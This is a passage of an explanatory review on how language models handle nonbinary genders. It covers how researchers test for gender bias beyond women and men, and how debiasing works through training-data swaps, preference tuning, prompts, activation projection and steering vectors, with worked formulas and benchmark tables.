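Shan and colleagues combined seven tests into one score, the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, and used it to evaluate 22 models. Most of the tests use "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. Each test is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is meant to be fairer, and the index is the simple average of the seven scores. The table gives the scores of four models.

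| Component | What it measures | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Whether the model keeps using the prompt's pronouns, equally well for every set | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment neutrality | How little the tone changes when the pronoun changes | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Non-toxicity | How little the toxicity changes | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
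| Counterfactual fairness | Share of paired replies that stay similar in meaning | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Stereotypical association | How evenly the model spreads pronouns when a friend has some trait, hobby or favourite colour | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Occupational fairness | The same for a friend with one of 80 jobs | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Performance equality | Whether accuracy on maths problems stays the same | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
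| Index | Average of the seven | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o ranked first of the 22 models, and Vicuna, a small open model, ranked last with a score of 0.49. The developers have since replaced most of these models, so the method will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

Pronoun recognition and performance equality use the same formula. If σ is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the pronoun sets and μ is its mean accuracy, then

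score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

If a model is right 90% of the time with "he", "she" and "they" and 40% of the time with each of the eight neopronouns, then μ is 0.54, σ is 0.22 and the score is 0.71. A second model that is right half as often, at 45% and 20%, also gets 0.71, because σ and μ have both halved. A model that failed nine times in ten with every pronoun would get 1, the maximum. The score therefore measures how evenly a model performs across pronouns, and judging how well it performs requires looking at its accuracy separately.

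Several other components have similar quirks. Non-toxicity, in spite of its name, would give full marks to a model that was equally rude about everybody. The tests of tone, toxicity and meaning compare replies at a setting that makes the output fairly random, so even a model that ignored pronouns completely would lose some points by chance. The stereotype and job scores are highest when a model uses all the pronoun sets equally often, which would mean writing "xe" as often as "he". GPT-2, a model from 2019, beats GPT-4o on both, probably because its writing is less predictable in general. (One passage in the paper's appendix also reads the stereotype score backwards and describes the fairest model, Phi-3, as the most stereotyped.)

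The results for each pronoun set are more useful than the average. Most of the large models kept "he" and "she" correctly more than 90% of the time, and the best did as well with "they". According to the paper's appendix, even the most advanced models rarely passed 50% on neopronouns, but this doesn't fit the paper's averages. Claude 4 Sonnet had a mean accuracy of 75% over all eleven sets, so even if it was perfect on "he", "she" and "they", it averaged at least about 66% on the other eight. The small models were far worse, and several often fell below 10%.

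When models replaced a neopronoun, they mostly chose "he" or "she" instead of the safer "they". Some avoided pronouns altogether. GPT-4o, for instance, continued a sentence about an auditor who goes by "em" with "The auditor will provide feedback independently". The index counts such answers as errors, although they don't misgender anyone. DeepSeek-R1 got stuck on an arithmetic problem about someone selling books because it couldn't determine whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typo. Shan and colleagues tested this model but left it out of the ranking because it didn't follow the format.

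No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt already contained one. "They" usually made up less than 10% of the pronouns for people with a stated job. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. A test that counts only "she" and "he" would show the tilt toward women but not how rarely the model used "they".

### Testing how models portray people

Stereotype benchmarks are especially likely to miss stereotypes about a group when their designers don't belong to it. Virginia Felkner and colleagues addressed this by involving the LGBTQ+ community in the design of WinoQueer, their 2023 benchmark for anti-LGBTQ+ bias. But LGBTQ+ is a broad category, so a model could get a good overall score even if it did badly on the items about nonbinary people.

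Hafner and colleagues tested how models associate gender with sex characteristics. They gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary", "transgender" and three other terms. The openings covered ten sex characteristics, including chromosomes and organs. No model ranked any other term above "a man" or "a woman".

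That alone proves little, since "nonbinary" is a rare word and most people are women or men. The researchers therefore added a baseline of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, "nonbinary" and the four other terms were consistently less probable than the typical random noun. For example, the model gave "windscreen" a higher probability than "nonbinary" as a description of a person with testosterone. In Mixtral, a larger and newer model, "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term from some Indigenous North American cultures) were also less probable than the typical random noun.

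Larger models also associated gender more strongly with sex. On a scale where zero means no preference for the conventional pairing, scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, and their rank correlation with model size was 0.89. This could matter for medical questions. Hafner and colleagues give the example of a transgender woman who gets irrelevant health advice because the model associates "woman" with having a uterus.

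The team then measured the probability of 110 illnesses after openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has". Compared with "a man", the terms for transgender and nonbinary people raised the probability of mental illnesses more than the probability of physical ones. The researchers didn't compare these associations with medical statistics, so the results can't separate prejudice from real differences in health. But some associations are clearly spurious. For example, GPT-2 gave coronavirus a lower probability for every transgender and nonbinary term. All these results come from the probabilities of single phrases, and a tuned chatbot might never say such phrases in a reply.

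*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compared 16 models' judgments with people's on which physical attributes go with which gender, including a nonbinary category. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people most, with an average correlation of 0.67. GPT-OSS-20B agreed least, at 0.17, and its correlation for the nonbinary category was slightly negative. A high score may not be desirable, because people have stereotypes about what a nonbinary person looks like, and a model that shared them would score well.

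Full replies are closer to what users see. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families act out everyday scenes with queer characters (people who are not both straight and cisgender) and with other characters. When asked where it worked, a Llama model playing a man described a job at a machinery plant and the farmland around the town. When playing a queer man, it described working as a librarian at a community centre that was "super inclusive and welcoming".

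A smaller Llama model then judged whether each text paid more attention to the character's gender or sexuality than to the situation. In workplace scenes where the tested model played the employee, texts about queer characters were judged to focus on identity more often, by 27 percentage points for Gemma and 57 to 64 points for the other models. When the tested model talked to the employee instead, the gap was at most about 10 points. In conversations between doctors and patients, however, Gemma focused on identity 34 points more often with queer patients when it played the doctor. When it played the patient, common topics were pronouns, transition and hormone therapy for queer patients, and appointments and symptoms for other patients.

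A realistic story about queer people may include the particular problems they face at work and at the doctor's. Ghosal and colleagues accept that these experiences may be more common for queer people, but point out that queer people also have ordinary conversations, which the models rarely wrote. Their stronger evidence is the size of the gaps, though the judge's own associations could have inflated them. The results also pool all queer identities, so they don't show how the models depict nonbinary people in particular.

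### Why an ambiguous name is not enough

First names that both women and men have, such as Leslie or Alex, are a poor substitute for data on nonbinary people, even though such data are scarce. Yet one of the few papers that Ghosh and Wilson credit with going beyond the binary had models predict gender from first names, with "neutral" as a third category.

The arithmetic is against it too. Suppose 1% of people are nonbinary, and they are three times as likely as anyone else to be called Leslie. Out of all the people called Leslie, the nonbinary share would be

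(3 × 0.01) / (3 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.03

so about 97% would still be women or men. The name also leaves out every nonbinary person called Emma or James.

A test that uses an ambiguous name measures what a model does when someone's gender is unspecified, and the model may well assign one anyway. In Kotek and colleagues' rewriting test, models added "he" more often than "she" when the person's name or job gave no clear hint of gender. Tests therefore need to vary the name and the pronoun separately. Kotek and colleagues did this by pairing 120 texts about people with ambiguous names equally with "he", "she", "they" and no pronoun. A model can also follow the name instead of the pronoun. When a prompt used "his" for someone named Sophia, Claude 4 Sonnet continued with "she".

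Pronouns indicate a person's gender better than names do, but still imperfectly. Watson and colleagues note that a nonbinary person may go by "she". The pronoun tests also assume that each person uses exactly one set of pronouns, but 31.6% of respondents to the survey in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* used more than one.

A neutral style doesn't work as a substitute either. When Fadaei and colleagues told models to come across as "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated them slightly masculine, at 2.73 on average on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). The scale also places being neither at the midpoint between the two. One nonbinary participant noted that their answer was about men and women only, "ignoring Nonbinary or any alternate gender presentations".

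### Whose views?

None of these tests measures opinion match for nonbinary people.

| Test | Pronouns | Portrayal | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MISGENDERED* and TANGO | Yes | No | No |
| Kotek and colleagues | Yes | Only stereotyped guesses about gender | No |
| Shan and colleagues | Yes | Tone and stereotypes | No |
| WinoQueer | No | Stereotypes | No |
| Hafner and colleagues | No | Links to sex and illness | No |
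| *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* | No | Appearance | No |
| Ghosal and colleagues | No | Topics, for queer people as a whole | No |

This is because researchers can write sentences with "xe" themselves, but to measure opinion match they need answers from real people, and none of the datasets discussed above has a usable nonbinary reference group. Collecting one is feasible, since about 400 nonbinary respondents would bring the margin of error on a 50% answer down to 5 points. They would have to answer the same questions as an existing panel, so that researchers could tell where their views differ from those of women and men, and where a model has attributed other people's views to them.

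## How does debiasing by retraining work?

Retraining debiases a model by adjusting its parameters. The oldest method below edits the text a model learns from, and later ones change which answers are rewarded during training. Researchers designed most of these methods, like most of the tests, to address bias between women and men.

### Swapping words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues swapped words using a two-way dictionary of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". The first two rows below show an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022). The last two show what copies with other pronouns would look like.

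| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer. |
| Two-way swap | He is a father of two kids and works as a software engineer. |
| Singular "they" | They are a parent of two kids and work as a software engineer. |
| "Xe" | Xe is a parent of two kids and works as a software engineer. |

Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its text, so adding swapped copies changes what it learns. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about software engineers, 80 about men and 20 about women. A model that matched these frequencies would write "he" 80% of the time. Swapping adds 80 sentences about women and 20 about men, which makes 100 of each and would lower that figure to 50%.

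Swapping gendered words with a dictionary alone causes mistakes, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues used grammatical labels to choose the right word. They also left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, such as "queen" in "Queen Elizabeth". With these rules, the method cut occupational bias by 66% in a program that works out which words refer to the same person. The program's accuracy barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4.

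Singular "they" needs more rules. In the third row, "is" becomes "are" and "works" becomes "work", but a verb that follows a name stays singular, as in "Sam works". "Xe" keeps the singular verb but has its own five forms. Some nouns, such as "uncle", have no common neutral equivalent. Replacing "they" with "she" is harder still, because a program must first determine that "they" means one person.

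Leaving "they" out of the swap also makes the word rarer. If the collection above had one more sentence, about an engineer who goes by "they", that sentence would be 1 in 101 before the swap and 1 in 201 afterwards, assuming the method copies only the sentences it can change. The share of "they" would fall by about half, even though the balance between women and men would improve.

*Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) notes that most earlier work on augmentation covered only masculine and feminine words. It instead added sentences with singular "they" to the training data of grammar correction systems. Covering more pronouns requires more training data. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that a two-way swap already doubles the data. A version for each of the eleven pronoun sets in the Gender Inclusivity Fairness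 Index would multiply the number of gendered sentences by eleven.

Swapped copies can also be false. For example, "American women won the right to vote nationwide in 1920" becomes "American men won the right to vote nationwide in 1920." In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that copies that ignore social context are one reason swapping can damage a model's general language ability. In their version, a larger model rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. The researchers then sample several rephrasings of each rewritten sentence and use the small model they want to debias to measure how much the rephrasings vary in meaning. They drop the sentences whose rephrasings vary most, for example the worst 30%.

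On five small models, including BERT and GPT-2, this method reduced bias more than plain swapping did and better preserved language ability. But its first step still swaps women and men, so the extra context doesn't improve how the models handle "they".

### Rewarding the less stereotyped answer

Preference tuning can debias a model if each training pair contrasts a stereotyped answer with a neutral one. Allam (2024) built more than 1,100 such pairs for *BiasDPO*, covering gender, race and religion. In one pair, the model must choose "he" or "she" for a nurse who gave a patient medication. The preferred answer is that the sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. The rejected answer is that "she" fits because nurses are usually women.

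Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns each pair into a number called the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. For a single pair, in the form given by *BiasGuard* (2025), it is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π(y | x), and a frozen copy from before training gives it π_ref(y | x). The first fraction is how many times more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy.

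Suppose the frozen copy gives the neutral answer about the nurse a probability of 0.02 and the stereotyped answer 0.08. (Real answers have much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start, the model is identical to the copy, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. After some training, the model gives both answers a probability of 0.04. With β = 0.1, the calculation is:

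Neutral answer: 0.1 × log(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.069

Stereotyped answer: 0.1 × log(0.04/0.08) ≈ −0.069

Loss: −log σ(0.069 + 0.069) ≈ −log 0.535 ≈ 0.626

The loss has fallen because the neutral answer gained probability relative to the stereotyped one. With β = 1, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.223 and the pressure for further change to 40% of its starting level, compared with 93% when β = 0.1. A high β therefore lets the model settle closer to the frozen copy.

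A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will give the neutral answer. If each answer's probability had fallen to 0.01, the loss would also be 0.626, although the neutral answer would be half as likely as before. The rest of its probability could have gone to an answer outside the pair, such as "he".

Allam used the pairs to train Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the gender questions in BBQ rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The best results came from a variant of the loss that trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, to avoid overfitting to the pairs. The nurse example could teach a model not to guess someone's gender, which would help nonbinary people too. But the prompt gives only "he" and "she" as options, so it doesn't teach the model to use "they".

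The choice of frozen copy also matters, because the loss measures only changes relative to it. Ovalle and colleagues measured the gap between negative portrayals of transgender and nonbinary identities and those of binary ones. In all four models, the gap ended up smaller when DPO started from the pretrained version than when it started from the instruction-tuned one. Starting from the pretrained version doesn't guarantee an improvement, though, and in the larger Llama model the gap widened from 3.9 percentage points to 9.5.

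Developers could catch some of this by checking the preferences themselves for bias. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading tuned models and found such a check only for Anthropic's Claude models. (The same loss can also move a model toward a group's opinions, if members of that group choose the preferred answers.)

### Weakening the influence of a stereotype

A model trained on individual pairs may unlearn a stereotype in one wording but keep it in another. In *Acmite* (October 2026), Lan, Cheng and colleagues tried instead to train against ideas shared by many biased examples. They started with two existing datasets of gender stereotypes and used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to reduce each example to a concept consisting of a group, a stereotype and a subject area. This produced 3,953 concepts. The model also wrote a fair reference for each concept, which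 keeps the group and the trait but drops the generalization. For example, the reference for the stereotype that women lack technical competence says that women can have technical expertise.

DeepSeek then turns the source examples into 3,704 neutral tasks. The model being debiased answers each task, and DeepSeek edits out any remaining gender assumptions. For each task, a search selects up to three relevant concepts that aren't near-duplicates.

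During training, the model predicts each next word of the edited answer three times: from the task alone, with a stereotype added to the prompt, and with the fair reference added instead. The loss has three parts:

L = L_anchor + λ_MI × L_MI + λ_dir × L_dir

The anchor term keeps the edited answer probable, so that the model doesn't forget how to do the task. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it measures how much the stereotype reveals about the model's answer. Lan and colleagues approximate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction with the stereotype, p, and the prediction without it, q:

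D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible next words. Suppose the only options are "he" and "she", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding a stereotype about technicians changes the probabilities to 0.8 for "he" and 0.2 for "she". Then D = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. D would be zero if the stereotype had not changed the probabilities.

The MI term misses stereotypes that the model already follows without prompting. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 with or without the stereotype, the term is zero even though the prediction is skewed. The dir term instead compares the model's prediction given the stereotype with its prediction given the fair reference. If the fair reference lowers the probability of "he" to 0.5, the dir term is 0.19, so training can still correct the skew. The two λ settings control each term's weight.

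Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the frozen model. In use, the system compares each input with the stored stereotypes and turns the adapter on only if the best match has a similarity of at least 0.60. This protects unrelated abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 69.2 with the adapter always on and 76.9 with the threshold, which activated the adapter on only 9% of the questions.

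The table shows the scores of all three models on all six benchmarks before and after debiasing. BBQ's bias score is in percent. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains maths problems.

| Benchmark | Best value | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped choices | 50 | 59.1 → 55.6 | 57.5 → 56.3 | 63.4 → 59.4 |
| StereoSet, stereotyped choices | 50 | 67.5 → 64.4 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 70.7 → 68.1 |
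| BBQ bias, ambiguous | 0 | −1.59 → −0.46 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 1.55 → 0.71 |
| BBQ bias, disambiguated | 0 | 1.18 → 0.58 | −1.62 → −1.07 | 3.26 → 2.59 |
| ARC-Challenge | 100 | 61.3 → 61.6 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 62.5 → 62.6 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 80.9 → 81.2 | 79.6 → 79.5 | 84.2 → 80.9 |
| PIQA | 100 | 77.2 → 76.9 | 69.6 → 69.4 | 79.9 → 79.3 |

Every bias score moved toward its ideal value, which is rare among debiasing methods. When Lan and colleagues tested Allam's method on the same models, it made the CrowS-Pairs score slightly worse for two of the three. But the improvements are modest, and all three models still prefer the stereotype in about two-thirds of StereoSet's items. Llama's maths score fell by three points, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell from 92.4% to 89.5%. Phi-4-mini therefore blamed somebody without evidence more often, although its errors were less one-sided.

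Most of the benefit comes from the MI term. Removing it reduced Phi-4-mini's average improvement across eight bias and language measures from 22.9% to 2.4%. Removing the dir term reduced it only to 18.3%.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments treat gender as binary. The similarity threshold could make this limitation worse, because a stereotype about nonbinary people might not resemble any stored concept closely enough to turn on the adapter.

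### Job statistics or parity?

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet treat an even split as ideal. Stories about workers could instead be compared with the real workforce. Gadhia and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through its training stages and compared its stories about fifteen jobs with 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The jobs were artist, author, carpenter, chef, doctor, engineer, entrepreneur, gardener, mechanic, nurse, professor, programmer, scientist, secretary and teacher.

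The prompts gave only a job and whether the person had gone to university. The team collected 9,600 stories from the four versions of the model, at four levels of randomness. Another language model labelled each character as male, female or neither. On other stories, whose prompts stated the character's gender, its labels were right 90.5% of the time. The analysis of the odds leaves out stories labelled as neither, so clearly nonbinary characters would have been either excluded or counted as women or men.

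In most jobs, the pretrained model already wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would suggest. Each later stage widened this gap, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and no stage reduced the odds that a character was a woman. Instruction tuning brought the largest increase, but the prompts might explain part of it, because the pretrained model continued a text while the tuned versions followed an instruction. The differences among the three tuned versions are less certain than the overall rise because their margins of error overlap widely.

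In a second set of 9,600 stories, where the prompt stated the gender, instruction tuning made the content of stories about men more varied by 0.99 standard deviations, but that of stories about women by only 0.27. After the last two stages, stories about women were not significantly more varied than the pretrained model's. Tuning therefore left stories about women less varied than stories about men, which is a form of flattening. Stories about women did not fall behind in this way when the model chose the gender itself.

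Whether tuning made the model more biased depends on whether the target is the actual workforce or parity. Suppose women hold 20% of the positions in a job, and the pretrained model makes 30% of the characters with that job women. By the last stage of tuning, the odds that a character is a woman are 3.14 times as high, which raises the share to 57%. The gap from the workforce share grows from 10 points to 37, while the gap from parity shrinks from 20 points to 7.

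Gadhia and colleagues use the job statistics as a reference point and say that models need not match them. That seems right, because job shares vary between countries and partly reflect past exclusion. Parity is also difficult to define, because someone has to decide which genders to count. A 50:50 split between women and men excludes nonbinary people, while an equal three-way split would make a third of engineers nonbinary. The job statistics don't solve this problem, because they also sort workers into women and men.

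A sensible target depends on the task. A model describing a real workforce should report the actual shares of men and women, but fiction can reasonably include a broader mix. When somebody asks which jobs to apply for, neither target is relevant, because the share of women in a job doesn't show whether they would be good at it.

### Training a model to rewrite text

The question of shares mostly disappears when a model edits an existing sentence instead of inventing a person. Rajeev and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, trained an adapter to rewrite English sentences in gender-inclusive language, for example by changing "fireman" to "firefighter". The adapter came third of nine in a competition. A language model, with spot checks by human experts, graded the removal of gender assumptions, the neutrality of the wording and the quality of the text. The adapter scored exactly 80%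 overall and on each criterion, so it is hard to tell from the scores where it is weak.

The choice of training examples can matter as much as the training method. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite biased Chinese sentences. In its DPO pairs, the preferred answer was a human edit and the rejected answer was a GPT-4 version that kept the bias, distorted the meaning or both.

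| Training | Similarity to human edits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.218 |
| DPO following Allam's approach | 0.223 |
| Human edits only | 0.248 |
| DPO with the new pairs | 0.286 |

DPO with poorly matched pairs barely helped, and training the model to imitate the human edits worked better. The metric, BLEU, measures overlap in wording, so a rewrite could score well and still keep the one biased word.

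Inclusive rewriting is also harder with pronouns than with job titles. "Firefighter" works for everyone, but changing "she" or "xe" to "they" misgenders a person who goes by the original pronoun. A rewriting model has to remove genders that the writer assumed while keeping those that people have stated, and neither competition scored this separately.

### Training a model to question stereotypes

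In *Debias It Yourself* (September 2026), Raj, Mansouri and colleagues took their training material from psychology. They turned five exercises for reducing people's prejudice into procedures for a language model.

| Exercise | Steps |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognize the stereotype, reflect on why it is unfair, replace it |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognize the stereotype, imagine someone who defies it, add details |
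| Individuation | Focus on the person, gather details about them, adjust the judgment |
| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, simulate their experience, use it in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

(A language model has no such interaction to recall, so it has to make one up.)

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the training examples, some of which are about nonbinary people. One example starts from the claim that nonbinary people make worse company leaders because they lack a traditional gender identity. The model being retrained learns to name the stereotype, explain that it ignores what nonbinary people can do, and then conclude that leadership depends on skill, experience and character.

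The full collection covers nine kinds of bias, with ten identities for each. The gender identities include nonbinary, agender, bigender, genderfluid and genderqueer. But each training run draws only 500 examples at random, so a run that covers all nine kinds of bias would include about 6 examples (500/90) about people described as nonbinary, and about 28 across these five identities.

The stereotypes are also generic, because the researchers inserted every gender identity into the same five templates about sports, emotional decisions, sensitivity, leadership and engineering. Ovalle and colleagues found that tuned models can portray transgender and nonbinary people as mentally unstable, a stereotype that none of the templates directly addresses.

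Training alone brought modest and inconsistent gains on five bias benchmarks. Having the model revise its own answer with one of the exercises, which requires no retraining, worked better. Revision alone ranked first for two of the three models, and training plus revision ranked first for the smallest. Training on gender examples also reduced kinds of bias that the training didn't cover, by up to 14.8%. Raj and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the models now process stereotypes differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well.

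The benchmarks also can't show what effect the nonbinary examples had. Ovalle and colleagues say that two of the five, WinoBias and Winogender, cover only women and men. For the other three, the main results include no separate score for nonbinary people.

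## How can a model be debiased without retraining it?

Retraining requires access to a model's parameters and a set of training examples. Less demanding methods leave the parameters unchanged and either add an instruction to the prompt or edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

A debiasing prompt is an instruction sent with the user's request. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "Ensure that your answers are fair and unbiased, and do not contain stereotypes." The model predicts its reply from text that includes this instruction. Because instruction tuning trained the model to follow requests, replies that comply become more probable.

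This way of debiasing a model requires the least data and computation. It needs no training examples, adds only a few words for the model to process, and works on commercial models whose parameters and activations are private. Having the model check its own answers takes slightly more computation. In Self-Debias, the version that Siddique and colleagues tested, the model writes several candidate answers, judges whether each contains social bias, and returns the first one it finds unbiased.

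A prompt can also cover nonbinary people without any data about them, for example by telling the model not to assume that a person is a woman or a man. The four anti-bias instructions in the hiring experiment below all mention gender, but none mentions nonbinary people.

A model prompted to ignore a person's demographic group still represents that group internally and may not comply. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) contrast such prompts with removing demographic information from the model's activations.

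### Gender as a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, each of these lists marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about women tend to fall in one part of this space and otherwise identical texts about men in another, the line between the two parts is a gender direction.

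To find the gender direction, researchers run paired texts through the model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) uses pairs such as "He is" and "She is". The simplest calculation subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 5) for texts about women and (2, 1) for texts about men. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points from the men's average toward the women's.

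Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between the paired texts vary most. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) did this for four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that this line mostly captured gender.

### Removing the direction

An edit called projection removes the part of an activation x that lies along v:

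x' = x − (x·v)v

The dot product x·v multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For x = (2, 1), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so

x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The average for women, (5, 5), has a dot product of 7 with v. Subtracting 7v gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so the two averages are now the same.

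As early as 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this idea to word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. They found a gender direction and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as job titles.

Removing one direction can leave traces of gender in other directions, so iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, and removes the direction the classifier used. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats the process until the classifiers can no longer predict gender.

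*LEACE* (2023) replaced this loop with a single formula. Karvonen and Marks explain that it makes the groups' average activations identical, which is enough to stop linear classifiers from telling the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that LEACE does this with the smallest average change to the activations. According to *MidSteer* (2026), LEACE is the same as simple projection when the activations average zero and their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so LEACE can usually erase a concept while changing the activations less than projection does.

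Making the groups' averages equal can leave other differences between them. Suppose half the texts about women had the value −1 on some dimension and half had 1, while all the texts about men had 0. Both averages would be 0, but a rule based on the distance from zero would separate the groups perfectly. A language model's calculations are not purely linear, so it could still use such a pattern.

### Adding a steering vector

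Another option is to push every activation by the same amount:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. With α = −2, the men's average in the example moves from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), as it did under projection. But the women's average also moves, from (5, 5) to (3.8, 3.4), so the two averages are as far apart as before. A fixed push along a gender direction can make a model's output more masculine or feminine, but it doesn't close the gap between the groups' activations. That may be one reason why *DSO*, by researchers at Apple, found that existing steering methods have limited success in making outcomes equally likely across groups.

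Researchers who use steering vectors for debiasing often compare biased text with unbiased text. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) compared GPT-2 Large's activations on 70 stereotyped and 70 neutral statements. The steering vector was the average activation for the neutral statements minus the average for the stereotyped ones.

The only evidence that the method worked is three sample outputs, with no bias score. After "Women are not suitable for", the steered model continued "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998", which is incoherent and still favours men. Another steered output was an instruction for women to let men go first. Only the third, about an unnamed group, was clearly less prejudiced than the original.

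Siddique and colleagues ran a more informative test on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. They built a vector for each of eight kinds of bias, each from 300 pairs of BBQ questions. The texts in a pair differed only in the answer letter, and one answer was less stereotyped than the other. The table gives the gender results and average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher is better in every row.

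| Test | No debiasing | Prompt | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 53.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, answers without stereotypes | 61.9 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 77.6 |
| StereoSet, combined bias and language score | 58.2 | 54.8 | Not tested | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

The steering vector came from BBQ questions, which partly explains its gain on BBQ. But it also did well on CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt did nearly as well on that test with far less effort, but it lowered the StereoSet score. Siddique and colleagues suggest this is because a biased sentence is more likely to follow a text that mentions bias.

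Fine-tuning on the same BBQ data was a weak baseline because it left MMLU accuracy barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The 16-point loss from adding one sentence to the prompt is also surprisingly large, and newer models might lose less.

On a validation set, a steering coefficient of 1.6 raised BBQ accuracy most, by 13.6 points on average, and higher coefficients began to damage the model's ability to answer questions at all. The best layer and strength also vary between models. *CogBias* (2026), which studied reasoning errors instead of bias against groups, got its best results from Llama 3.3 70B at layer 10 with strengths of 3 to 5, and from Qwen2.5 72B at layer 0 with strengths of 7 to 8.

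When Rajeev and Jagadeeshan steered Gemma 3 4B to respond to sexist statements, steering that was too weak left the bias in place, while steering that was too strong caused repetition and ran words together. All 47 outputs they examined had a fault. The most common, in 25 outputs, was changing more of the sentence than necessary. In another case, the model changed "Boys are careless" to "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility," which includes nonbinary people only by extending the insult to them.

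### Switching off single features

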